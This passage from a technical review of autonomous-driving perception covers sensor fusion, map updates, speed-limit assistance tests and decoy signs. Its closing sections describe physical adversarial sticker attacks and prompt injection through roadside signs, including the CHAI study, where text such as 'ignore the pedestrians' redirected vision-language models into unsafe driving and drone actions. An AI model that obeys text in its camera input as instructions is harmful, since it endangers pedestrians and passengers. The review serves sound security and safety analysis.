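In the broadest comparison, *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors under 16 kinds of simulated corruption. On average, the detectors kept 55% to 67% of their score on clean data. Is-Fusion, the most accurate on clean data, kept 62%, while the slightly less accurate CMT kept the most, so a high clean score is a poor guide to robustness. Losing some camera views or some lidar echoes alone had little effect, but losing both at once did substantial harm. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also removes sensors at random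 in training, reports only modest gains when conditions physically degrade both sensors. This is a serious limitation because heavy snow affects cameras and lidar together.

### Which objects each sensor misses

All these tests give one score for a whole dataset. Cao and colleagues instead asked which sensor finds which objects. They avoided the problem of opaque weights by running a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, separately on the same scenes. For each object that human annotators had labelled, they recorded whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither did. They covered about 0.4 million labelled objects from nuScenes, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset. The table shows the percentages for the 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation data.

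| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m away | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
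| 30–50 m away | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m away | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

The two detectors disagreed on 31% of objects, and they missed the same objects more often than they would have if their errors were independent. An object's size strongly affects which detector finds it. A truck returns many laser pulses even from far away, while a cone may return fewer than five, so the camera alone found cones almost six times as often as trucks. Cones are the only object type in the table for which "camera only" is more common than "lidar only".

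Cao and colleagues emphasise that camera-only detections peak between 10 and 30 metres, where engineers usually expect lidar to be stronger. The peak is small, at 11.3% against 10.4% at closer range, and in the same band lidar alone found twice as many objects as the camera alone. Direction has a clearer effect: the lidar detector found a larger share of objects than the camera detector by 7 percentage points in front of the car and by 20 points behind it, perhaps because the rear camera's wider lens spreads its pixels more thinly.

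Simple rules extracted from the data combine conditions such as distance and the number of lidar points on an object. If a car is within 30 metres and has at least 50 lidar points on it, both detectors find it 89% of the time. If an object is more than 50 metres away and has fewer than five points, both miss it 91% of the time. The rule for relying on the camera, which covers cones and pedestrians with fewer than five points, holds only 54% to 67% of the time, too rarely to support a hard switch from one sensor to the other.

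These percentages reflect the two detectors tested more than cameras and lidar in general. With an older camera detector, FCOS3D, the camera-only share for pedestrians was 6.4% instead of 13.7%, though still higher than the share for cars. The results also depend on the rule for counting a detection, which required the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, to share more than 30% of their combined area. A car 4.5 metres long can be 2.4 metres out of place lengthwise and still pass, but a cone 40 centimetres wide fails if it is 22 centimetres out. Some of the "neither" cases for small objects are therefore probably detections in slightly the wrong place, which would still be a reason to slow down. Cao and colleagues varied this threshold and the confidence threshold, and the main patterns held. They did not count false alarms or separate the results by weather or lighting.

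### Putting measured reliability into a network

Cao and colleagues then turned their results into a map that engineers can inspect. For each cell of the grid, it estimates the share of objects that each detector would find there, using the cell's distance, its direction and the current density of lidar points. A small added layer computes a score for each sensor in each cell:

score = learned feature score + λ × log(reliability)

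The layer converts the two scores into weights that add up to one and multiplies each sensor's features by its weight. With equal feature scores, a λ of 1, and map reliabilities of 0.4 for the camera and 0.8 for the lidar, the camera's weight is one third and the lidar's is two thirds.

The map raised TransFusion's mAP by 1.3 points, to 68.8, and BEVFusion's by 1.1, to 69.6. Further training without the map raised BEVFusion's score by only 0.3 points, and a random map lowered it by 0.2, so most of the gain came from the measured reliability. With the map, FUTR3D gained 0.4 points, and GAFusion, which already adapts its weighting to the scene, gained 0.1 (not statistically significant).

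Those are modest gains, and the main advantage is that an engineer can check the map before the car drives. But the map is only part of the calculation, because the network still learns the feature score and λ, and the original merging layers still apply their own hidden weights afterwards. The map also doesn't reflect the camera's condition, so mud on the lens would leave its reliability figure unchanged. A vehicle would still need degradation detection.

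Other designs estimate reliability as the car drives. For example, *SARFusion* (2026) combines an estimate for the whole scene with evidence about each possible object, then sends that object to a camera, lidar or combined branch of the network. Such designs can respond to conditions that a fixed map leaves out, but their estimates are again learned, and engineers cannot easily check them.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

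Networks that combine cameras with radar usually depend more on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted one sensor at a time in five such networks. Heavily blurring the images cut the mAP of one detector, CRN, by about a quarter, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by about 3%. Camera-lidar networks depend more on the lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that every model tested lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar than from corrupted images.

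Bad radar data may have little effect because of a filtering step that can also discard correct readings. Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors commonly propose objects from the images first and keep only the radar readings that match a proposal. This filters out false radar echoes, but if the camera misses a pedestrian, the detector may also discard a correct radar reading of that pedestrian because it has no proposal to match.

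Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against each other while the car drives. One measure they suggest resembles the normalised squared difference in the previous section, but divides the gap between two distance estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. Here too, a high value suggests that a sensor has become unreliable but does not show which one. Comparing the sensors' confidence may not identify it either, because a network can assign high confidence to a corrupted image.

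A small network could predict the current scene from the previous merged maps and the car's own motion, and the software could then compare each sensor's data with that prediction. If the camera's data differs sharply and the radar's does not, the camera is more likely to be wrong, and the merging layers should give it less weight. This is the learned equivalent of checking readings against a Kalman filter's prediction, and it has the same weakness. If a lens has been getting dirtier for ten minutes, the earlier maps already contain the errors, and the prediction may match the bad images. Zhou and colleagues propose this design but have not tested it.

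### Flagging conflicts explicitly

All the networks above produce a list of objects with no record of whether the sensors agreed. A neuro-symbolic design, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, can keep that record. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called InfoCoordiBridge. It runs separate camera, lidar and radar detectors alongside BEVFusion, and each outputs objects in the same format.

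Fixed rules then match the reports that describe the same object and combine their properties. Each source's weight depends on its past reliability, current confidence and uncertainty, and consistency with the other sources. It also depends on the property, with lidar given more weight for position and radar for speed. BEVFusion uses the same camera and lidar data as two of the other detectors, so the software combines related estimates by covariance intersection. It marks a property as ambiguous if no object type has enough support, or if any source's value fails a chi-squared test against the combined estimate. Each object's record lists the sensors that contributed to it and any flags, so an engineer can trace a decision to its sources.

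On nuScenes, InfoCoordiBridge scored 70.9 mAP, between BEVFusion's 70.2 and the 71.7 of GraphBEV, the best detector in the comparison. Liu, Shi and colleagues also found that when two sources reported the same object but disagreed about a property such as its type or heading, InfoCoordiBridge produced a single correct record in 91.7% of cases, while none of the alternatives exceeded 5%. But the alternatives were weak. One kept every report, so it could not resolve any conflict, and the others used general-purpose language models with no training for the task. Keeping every report also found slightly more of the real objects, 92.5% against InfoCoordiBridge's 89.2%, so InfoCoordiBridge's cleaner list left out some real objects.

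The flag needs more testing. The published chi-squared test compares each source's deviation with the uncertainty of the combined estimate alone, which can be much smaller than the normal error of an imprecise sensor. Ordinary errors could therefore trigger many flags, and the published results do not show how often a flag marks a real conflict. InfoCoordiBridge passes its records to a language model that recommends an action. In a related test, such models took 2.5 to 4.5 seconds to answer a question about a driving scene, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 35 to 63 metres. In an emergency, the flags would have to go straight to the planning software.

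## Reconciling the map with signs, signals and road markings

When a prior map conflicts with the car's sensors, one of them may be in error, or the road may have changed since it was accurately mapped.

### What the map contributes

To use a map, a car must know its position on it. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from CaiNiao, Alibaba's logistics company, that finds the car's position by matching the lane lines, road edges and crosswalks in camera images with those on the map. In one test, the average error was 12.5 cm sideways, 63 cm lengthwise and 0.32 degrees in heading.

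The vehicle's estimated position and heading are accurate enough to predict where a signal will appear in the camera image. For a traffic light 60 metres ahead, the heading error shifts the expected position by about 33 cm, and the sideways error can add another 12.5 cm. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the combined error is about 15 pixels, so the software can search a small patch of the image and ignore brake lights and shop signs elsewhere. The patch needs a wide margin because a tenth of the heading errors exceed 0.71 degrees.

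A map can also record which lanes each signal and sign governs. If a junction has a red arrow for the left-hand lane and a green light for the others, the camera detects both, and the map links each one to its lane. Speed signs need the same kind of link, because a car staying on the motorway should not brake for an exit's 50 km/h sign. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010), an early attempt to combine a camera with a navigation map, pointed out that some signs apply only to an exit lane, and that a smaller sign underneath may restrict the limit to one lane or one class of vehicle.

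The map helps most when the car cannot see something at all. If a parked lorry hides a stop sign, the map still shows it, and the car can start slowing down before the sign comes into view.

### Noticing that the road has changed

To detect a change, the software compares what the map predicts with what the sensors find. Suppose a road crew has moved a lane line one metre to the left. If the standard deviation is 16 cm for the car's sideways position and 15 cm for the camera's measurement of the line, the normalised squared difference is 1/(0.16² + 0.15²), or about 21. That is well above the 99% threshold of 6.6, so the software should conclude that the line no longer matches the map. A shift of less than about 56 cm would fall below the threshold and go undetected.

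However, the car may have used the same lane lines to find its position. If the crew moved every line by a metre, the car could match them all to the map by placing itself a metre to one side of its true position. The software therefore has to identify outdated features before or while it uses the map to locate the car. Du and colleagues' system does both at once. When it ignored the features it judged outdated, the average sideways error fell from 16.3 to 12.5 cm.

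Du and colleagues' network takes camera images and map features as input and sorts the features into matched, outdated and new. If a feature is on the map but no longer on the road, the network should give it a low confidence score, which marks it as outdated. A lane line that has moved counts as one outdated feature and one new one. Public datasets contain few real changes, so the researchers trained the network on maps they had altered by deleting some features and inventing others.

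Du and colleagues tested whether their network could tell if a crosswalk had appeared or disappeared, using Trust but Verify, a dataset with more than 200 scenes of real changes. The network was right for 48.9% of changed scenes and 66.0% of unchanged ones, an average of 57.4%. The dataset's original method scored 40.0% and 68.2%, an average of 54.1%, and random guessing would average 50%. The network missed just over half of the changes, although Du and colleagues describe it as highly sensitive to them.

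With error rates like these, a single warning is weak evidence, so the fleet has to combine evidence from many passes. If 1% of the crosswalks on a map have changed, a warning about one crosswalk raises the probability that it has changed from 1% to only 1.4%. Raising that probability to 99% would take roughly 200 passes on average if the errors were independent from one pass to the next. A large taxi fleet could probably collect that many on a busy street within days, but a quiet street might take months. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same faded paint can cause the same error in every car that passes.

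Repeated passes also improve the map. In RTMap, each car uploads the features it observes with an uncertainty for every point, and a server combines them, giving more weight to the more precise points. The cars use the updated map on later drives. On straight roads, the map's mean average precision was 45.6 after two passes and 57.6 after three. When the server weighted all points equally, three passes gave only 50.7. The test used just 15 short recordings, so the exact gains are uncertain.

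The server also has to distinguish permanent changes from temporary obstructions. A line of parked lorries can hide a crosswalk from one car after another, so the data looks much as it would if the crosswalk had been removed. RTMap relies on later passes to outweigh such results, and Du and colleagues leave a dedicated obstruction detector to future work.

Even after a correct warning, the map still has to be repaired. Many maps have a layer of laser points that represents the shape of the surroundings and another layer for lanes and signs. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating city-scale maps, describes support for updating the point layer as very limited. Camera images can reveal that something has changed, but the detected change often lacks precise geometry or is misaligned with the map, so the software may be unable to identify which points to delete.

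### How far to trust a detection

Bayes' rule combines what the map leads the car to expect with what the detector reports. Suppose a stop-sign detector fires on 99% of real signs and 1% of other objects. If p is the probability that an object is a real sign before the detector examines it, then:

P(sign | detection) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

On an open stretch of road with no junction and no sign on the map, the probability that an object is a real sign might be 0.1% before the detector fires. Out of 100,000 such objects, 100 would be real signs. The detector would fire on 99 of those and on 999 of the other 99,900 objects, so only 99 of its 1,098 detections, or 9%, would be real. At a junction where the map shows a stop sign, the initial probability might be 90%, and the same detection raises it to 99.9%.

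If the detector finds nothing at the junction, the same rule lowers the probability of a sign from 90% to 8%, so somebody has probably removed it. But this assumes that the camera had a clear view. If a lorry is in the way, the detector will find nothing whether or not the sign is there, so the probability should stay at about 90%. Software that ignores visibility would dismiss the hidden sign, even though the map is most useful when the camera can't see the sign.

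The low prior can also lead the system to dismiss a real sign. If a road worker puts up a temporary stop sign on the open road and the detector identifies it correctly, the calculated probability that it is real is still only 9%. A second detection would raise this to 91% if it were independent of the first. But successive images of one object are not independent, because an advertisement that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Other evidence of roadworks is more useful. If cones and a parked works lorry raise the prior to 20%, one detection raises the probability to 96%. Roadworks remain difficult in practice, and Waymo has issued a recall over construction zones.

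A 9% chance may still be enough to justify stopping, depending on the harm each error would do. Stopping has the lower expected harm when:

p > harm of an unnecessary stop / (harm of an unnecessary stop + harm of missing a real sign)

Here p is the probability after the detection. If missing a real sign is 50 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, the threshold is about 2%, and the car should stop. On a fast road, where an unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision, missing the sign might be only five times as harmful. The threshold is then 17%, and the car should not stop on this evidence alone. It can still slow down slightly, which has little downside and gives the camera time to get a clearer view. An engineer has to choose these ratios, and no value is obviously correct. The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are accidental, which is false if somebody designs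 a sign to deceive it.

### Speed limits in Europe

Intelligent speed assistance is the most widespread system that combines signs with a map. It shows the driver the current limit and either warns them when they exceed it or limits the car's speed. The European Union has required it in every new car since 2024, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. It is driver assistance, so the driver can override it and remains responsible for the speed.

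*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose the technology, but describes a camera, satellite positioning and an up-to-date map as the most reliable combination. The camera reads the numbers on signs, and the map helps with limits that are not shown as a number on a sign, such as the national default for a motorway or a town. If the sources conflict, a sign with a number should take precedence over any other information available in the car.

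This fixed order avoids the problem with the temporary stop sign, because a new sign overrides an old map even when the sign is unexpected. But if the camera misreads a sign, the error overrides the map too. The software also has to decide whether a sign applies to the vehicle's lane before giving it precedence, and it may need the map to do that.

The regulation requires the system to determine a new speed limit within two seconds of passing the sign, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. In a road test, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance, and for at least 80% on each type of road (urban, rural and motorway). These requirements apply to undamaged, uncovered signs that are visible to the camera for at least a second, but not in blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow.

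Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for about 7,200 km and checked whether each showed the correct speed limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express reported the results.

| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the 90% threshold by distance. Scores by distance and by change of limit differ because a car can miss a change and correct itself soon afterwards. Suppose a 100 km drive includes 50 changes of limit, and the car shows the wrong limit for 200 metres after ten of them. The car is right for 98% of the distance but at only 80% of the changes. The 80% figure is more useful for safety, since the limit often drops where the road becomes more dangerous, such as at the edge of a village.

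In the tests, all three cars displayed limits that do not legally exist in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph, as Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reported. If the cruise control follows such a reading, the car may brake or accelerate sharply. A simple check against a list of legal limits would catch these errors. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. LEDs often flicker too fast for people to notice, so a short camera exposure can capture some of them while they are off. A stored map is little help with these signs because it cannot contain a limit that changes with the traffic, as *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* noted in 2010.

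Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, now scores accuracy both ways. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025), in use since January 2026, requires a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. The test is tougher in some respects, but the score for changes covers only the types of speed limit that the manufacturer claims to recognise. Urban roads, where limits probably change most often, make up only 5% to 10% of the distance in each country.

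Euro NCAP also gives one point for maps updated at least every three months and two for a continuous stream of speed-limit data. The EU regulation only requires manufacturers to offer map updates once a year. If, purely for illustration, 0.1% of speed limits changed each week, about 5% of the limits on a yearly map would be wrong just before its update, compared with about 1.3% on a map updated every three months.

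In July 2026 Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) over about 400 km in Belgium. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches it drove around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

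The camera therefore seems to have read the signs correctly, with the error coming later. An outdated map could have overridden the sign, or the software could have dropped the limit after a turn, although a zone limit applies until a sign ends it. The test does not show which happened. Tesla did not comment to Reuters, but had said in a study released in September 2026 that cars using the system match the speed of surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively.

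### Limits that depend on the time

Some speed limits apply only at certain times. In the United States, a school-zone sign may lower the limit during listed hours, while a beacon is flashing, or when children are present. Depending on the sign, the software must not only read the number but also check the time and school calendar, detect whether the beacon is flashing, or look for children nearby. A map can store the usual hours, but it will not include a school's decision to send children home early because of snow.

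The European Commission allows a speed assistance system that cannot handle conditions such as the time of day to assume the most common situation. For a school zone, that would usually be the higher limit, since the lower one applies for only a few hours a week. A driver using speed assistance can notice the children and slow down, but a driverless taxi has to determine which limit applies.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency received the petition on 23 September and opened a file on 9 October. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, Model Ys and Cybercabs, with the automated driving system engaged. The evidence includes three videos, and the agency lists four incidents, with no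 crashes or injuries.

Tesla Robotaxis are alleged to speed in school zones, but NHTSA has not yet opened a defect investigation. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to accept or reject the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). If NHTSA accepts it, a formal investigation will follow, which could lead to a recall. The agency's summary does not identify a cause. The cars could have missed the signs, misjudged whether the zones were active, or matched the speed of surrounding traffic.

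When the software cannot tell whether a school zone is active, slowing down unnecessarily is again the less harmful error. Driving 300 metres at 20 mph instead of 35 takes about 14 seconds longer, but hard braking at 7 metres per second squared then stops the car in about 6 metres instead of 17, excluding the distance travelled before the brakes are applied.

### Storing the map or building it while driving

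Some designs rely heavily on a detailed map made in advance, while others build most of the map from live sensor data, which engineers call online mapping. Waymo relies more on the stored map and Tesla on live sensing, although Tesla uses map data too.

The main argument for building the map live is that preparing one in advance takes so much work. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how people have to mark the road's geometry to the centimetre, turn it into routes and check the result. Keeping the map current is even harder, because nobody has found a reliable way to detect every local change. The researchers had this problem on their own campus, where they could not obtain an accurate map of an area under construction. A live map avoids this problem and also works on unsurveyed roads.

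But a live map contains only what the sensors can see on that drive. Du and colleagues argue that perception errors and dense traffic limit it too much for the hardest driving. They would use live mapping alone for basic functions such as lane centring and emergency braking, and add a stored map for dense city streets and left turns across oncoming traffic. In their tests, the live map was set to extend 36 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.6 seconds and needs about 48 metres to stop comfortably. Other systems may map farther ahead, but distant markings occupy few pixels and other vehicles often hide them.

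Du and colleagues also compared their stored map with three methods that build a map live. On straight roads, the live methods scored 37 to 40, against 57.6 for the stored map after three passes. On turns, they scored 26 to 28, against 55.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the live methods, because Du and colleagues added random errors to the car's position, with standard deviations of 0.75 metres sideways and 1.5 metres lengthwise. A car needs an accurate position to add features to a shared map, but it can follow a lane line it sees without knowing its exact position on that map.

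The two designs also fail in different places. A stored map is most dangerous where the road has changed, because it can be precise but wrong, and the software may have no indication of the error. A live map is weakest where the view is poor, which happens far more often, but the software can usually detect that its view is blocked and slow down. It therefore makes sense to store a map but let live evidence override it. The car would drive at normal speed on the stored map where the sensors confirm it, and more slowly on the live map where they do not. The weak point is change detection, since a system that misses half of all altered crosswalks will often fail to switch to the live map.

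## Images and written text that pass for road signs

Live evidence should override an outdated map only if it comes from a real sign, not from an advertisement or a prankster's board.

### Accidental decoys

The best-known cases involve Teslas in 2020 and 2021, when the company's traffic-light feature was new. Gulf Today (July 2021) described footage by a driver, Jordan Nelson, whose car repeatedly took the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, collected similar reports from other owners. Some cars mistook the sun for a red light. One began to slow on a 40 mph road because it took a Burger King sign for a stop sign. Another always stopped in the middle of a road at the same spot, where a billboard had a picture of a stop sign.

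The oddest case involved real traffic lights. A driver travelling at 80 mph or more saw an endless trail of them on the car's screen, and it turned out that the truck ahead was carrying a load of switched-off lights, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*

A falsely detected traffic light of any colour could have slowed the car, because Tesla's manual for the early feature said that the car slowed as it approached a detected light even if the light was green. Levin argues that detecting too many lights and stop signs is safer than detecting too few, but he also warns that slowing unexpectedly at highway speed is dangerous. Tesla has since changed its software a great deal, but Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, lists misidentified road signs among the results of a recent study.

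### Telling a decoy from a sign

The easiest way to tell the moon from a traffic light is by distance. The moon is about half a degree wide, as is a 30 cm signal lamp seen from 33 metres away, so a single image may not separate the two. But a car travelling at 50 km/h halves that distance in 1.2 seconds, which would make the lamp look twice as wide and leave the moon's apparent width unchanged. Two cameras 30 cm apart, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, would show the lamp at 33 metres shifted by 18 pixels between their images and the moon not shifted at all. Lidar would receive an echo from the lamp's housing and none from the moon.

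Once the software knows the distance, it can calculate the object's real size:

width = width in pixels × distance / focal length

A stop sign 75 cm wide at 30 metres and a picture of one 2 metres wide at 80 metres both measure 50 pixels across in a camera image. If lidar puts the object at 80 metres, it must be 2 metres wide, which is too big for a normal stop sign, although a life-size picture would pass this test.

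Position helps the software tell many billboards from road signs, because billboards tend to stand higher and farther from the road. The software can't apply this check too strictly, because road crews put temporary signs in unusual places. It also can't ignore every sign on a vehicle, since an American school bus has a stop sign that swings out from its side, and drivers must obey it.

Requiring a detection to persist for several frames removes brief errors, such as those caused by a reflection in a window, but not errors caused by a billboard. Motion is the useful cue for the truck, because a car approaches a fixed traffic light at its own speed but stays at roughly the same distance from lights on a truck ahead. Radar can measure this difference directly. The endless trail on the screen suggests that the software kept adding new stationary lights to the road instead of tracking a few moving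 ones.

The map and the surrounding traffic provide further evidence. A traffic light in the middle of a motorway has a low prior probability, like the unexpected stop sign in the previous section. After a billboard causes one false stop, the fleet operator can add it to the map. If the cars ahead pass a supposed red light without braking, the light is less likely to be real, although they may have passed just before it changed. All of these checks can also reject a genuine sign, so the software should use them to adjust the probability that a sign is real, without letting any single check rule it out.

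### Altered and projected signs

Researchers have also deliberately caused errors in sign detectors. A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that achieved one or both with stickers or printed posters on physical signs. It also cites experiments with shadows, infrared laser reflections and "phantom" images that appear for only a split second.

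Most of this work is mainly of historical interest because it tested research models rather than cars. Only two of the six studies included a production vehicle, and each tested just one vehicle model. Some of the methods also have obvious weaknesses. An image projected onto a wall has no depth, so lidar measures a flat wall where the camera detects a pedestrian or a sign. Software that requires three detections at ten frames a second will reject an image that lasts less than a fifth of a second, but not one that lasts half a second.

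### Tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues, who presented their study at a security conference in February 2025, tested three published hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which. They placed stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of an empty car park and drove towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They tested 30 combinations of attack, sign, car and research model used to design the pattern, and ran each one three times.

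The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both of those were attacks on the same car's stop-sign detection, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit detection. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for the same attacks transferred from one research model to another.

One likely reason is that attackers design a pattern to exploit the quirks of a model they can study, while manufacturers keep their models secret. A pattern that works on one model may have no effect on another.

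Wang and colleagues emphasise a different reason, which is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. One short detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, so an attack that makes a false sign appear only has to work once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach.

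Suppose a sign is in view for m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise it, and an attack succeeds in period i with probability fᵢ. If the periods are independent, then:

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

With five periods and a 0.5 probability of success in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measurements of the three hiding attacks on the research models they were designed for. The attacks worked in 48% to 87% of images on average, but the calculated chance of hiding a stop sign for the whole approach was 5% to 45%. For two attacks by an earlier team, tested on research models they were not designed for, the formulas gave a 12% chance of hiding a sign and a 64% chance of faking one.

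The formulas probably exaggerate the gap. A sticker that works in one second will often work in the next, since the light and the sign are the same. If the periods were perfectly correlated, both probabilities in the example above would be 50%. The results from the cars also only partly fit the explanation. The car with no memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that failed had a memory. Differences between the models may therefore matter more than memory.

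The slow speed also gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. They did not test appearing attacks on the cars, so the greater danger from false signs has been calculated but not measured.

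Remembering signs is still useful, because a lorry can block a real sign just after the camera detects it. A sensible compromise would be to remember a sign while the view is blocked, but to drop it if the camera sees the spot clearly and finds no sign.

### When a model treats a sign as an instruction

A conventional sign detector chooses from a fixed list of signs, so it has no category for a board with the words "ignore the pedestrians". A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can read those words and may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where text that the model should treat as data changes its instructions.

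The risk may grow as models get better at reading. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, switched from its assigned task to one written on the image 15.8% of the time. They concluded that the attack depends on the model's skill at both recognising characters and following instructions.

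In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University applied the idea to vehicles. They used an automated search to find signs that would make a model choose an action the attacker wanted. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on driving and drone tasks. The work was due to appear at a 2026 IEEE security conference, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

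For driving, the researchers used DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images and then asks it for an action. They digitally added signs to still photographs from the nuScenes dataset. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen action 81.8% of the time. In one scene, the correct action was to brake for people on a crosswalk. With the sign added, the model identified the pedestrians but still recommended turning left.

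The signs worked equally well on photographs that the search had not used. With a sign, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without one. InternVL chose it in 51% of the new photographs with a sign, but also in 33% without one, so many of the apparent successes were ordinary errors.

The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university building, with a second robotic car blocking its way. GPT-4o, using the camera images, told the first car to go ahead 87.8% of the time when the sign was on the second car and 92.5% when it was beside it, compared with 4.3% when there was no sign. In one case, GPT-4o wrote about the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then concluded that the sign meant it was safe to proceed. In a drone simulator, a sign diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of landings.

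These failures are serious, but Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL, general-purpose models from 2024 without special training for driving, rather than a commercial robotaxi or production car. The models chose actions from camera images alone, and no separate system checked whether the path was clear. The attacker also knew the model's standing instructions and could try many signs on it in advance. The 81.8% figure therefore measures how easily a sign can mislead one component, and a vehicle's overall risk depends on what that component controls.

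### How deployed systems use these models

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, for example, the fusion encoder may find the lane clear, but the vision-language model can suggest another route. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

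Waymo calls its vision-language model's contributions "hints". The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. In DriveLM, by contrast, the vision-language model chooses the action.

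However, the model is also meant to read text. Vanhoucke's Waymo presentation in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* included a model working out whether a car could park in a particular spot on a Wednesday at 4pm. Tsui's slide in *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists "rationales & text tokens" among the outputs of the company's AI system. Waymo does not explain in either of its posts how much weight the system gives the hints or how it handles an instruction on a roadside board.

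Other companies give a single network more control. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, and quotes a Waymo executive who says that such systems alone don't meet Waymo's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. End-to-end systems don't have to produce text, so the CHAI results may not apply to them.

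They are more relevant to Nvidia's Alpamayo. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo's vision-language model writes out its reasoning, and the component that plots the path uses both the camera features and the model's internal record of that reasoning. Misleading text could therefore change the path by changing the reasoning. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested a related weakness by altering the typed navigation commands that Alpamayo 1.5 accepts. Attacks on the content of its reasoning succeeded 44% to 63% of the time but raised the simulated collision rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. The attacks evidently corrupted the reasoning much more often than they caused a crash, though typed commands are not the same as roadside signs.

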